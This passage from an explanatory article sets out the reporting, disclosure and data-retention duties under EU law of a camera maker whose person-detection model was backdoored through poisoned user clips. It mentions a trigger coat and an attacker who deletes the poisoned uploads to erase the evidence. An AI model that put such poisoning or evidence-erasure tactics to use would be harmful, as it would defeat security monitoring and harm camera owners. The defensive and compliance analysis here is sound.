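- a fuller notification within 72 hours, by 15:00 on 17 April;
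- a final report on the vulnerability within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure, by 30 April if the return to January's model counts as one;
- a final report on the severe incident within a month of the fuller notification, by 17 May if the maker sent that on the last day.

The maker should record when and why it became certain. When the reporting platform opened, its form for severe incidents had a field for the time of detection, but the field for awareness of an exploited vulnerability was not due until a later release.

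The maker also has to inform affected users, but publishing a full description of the coat before the cameras have installed the older model would show burglars how to avoid detection. The maker could first warn owners that person alerts may fail and ask them to switch on the motion notices, then publish the details once most cameras have updated.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, if the backdoor had come from the public pre-trained network, the maker would have to report it only if someone had exploited it in the maker's own camera. The maker would still have to fix the backdoor and tell the network's publisher about it, unless the publisher already knew.

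#### Retained data and the duty to delete

A maker can restore January's model from its stored weights alone, but it needs the clips, labels and records from several months to show that the model was good and to train a clean replacement. If it had deleted each month's clips after training, it could still test the coat on old models, but it couldn't find out who had sent the poisoned data or whether the same account had planted a second pattern.

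Keeping the clips creates a different legal problem. They show identifiable people, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long the maker may store them. Owners can withdraw their consent and ask for deletion, and the maker normally has a month to respond. The Cyber Resilience Act does not override these rules. An attacker could exploit them by uploading poisoned clips in January and asking for their deletion in February. The backdoor would stay in the model's weights, but the evidence would be gone by April. The GDPR has an exception for data needed for legal claims, but in February the maker would not yet know that it had a claim to make.

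A maker can reduce the conflict by telling owners in advance that it keeps shared clips for, say, six months for security investigations, and by deleting them on schedule. Its data protection lawyers would need to advise on whether it may refuse a request to delete a clip sooner. When it does delete a clip, it could keep the hash, the upload date, the label history, a coded account number and a list of the models trained on the clip. Even this reduced record may count as personal data, and it can't show what was in the clip.

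ETSI's requirement to delete data securely when decommissioning a model could cause a similar problem if the maker treated each monthly model as decommissioned once it was replaced. The maker should instead define decommissioning as the end of the product line or of the retention period.

The standing collection is a more durable solution, because the people who appear in its clips can give the maker written permission to keep them. Each year the maker could train a model on this collection alone and store it as both the permanent reference and an emergency replacement. That model would probably be less accurate on unusual porches, but no camera owner could have poisoned it, and owners' deletion requests would not affect it.
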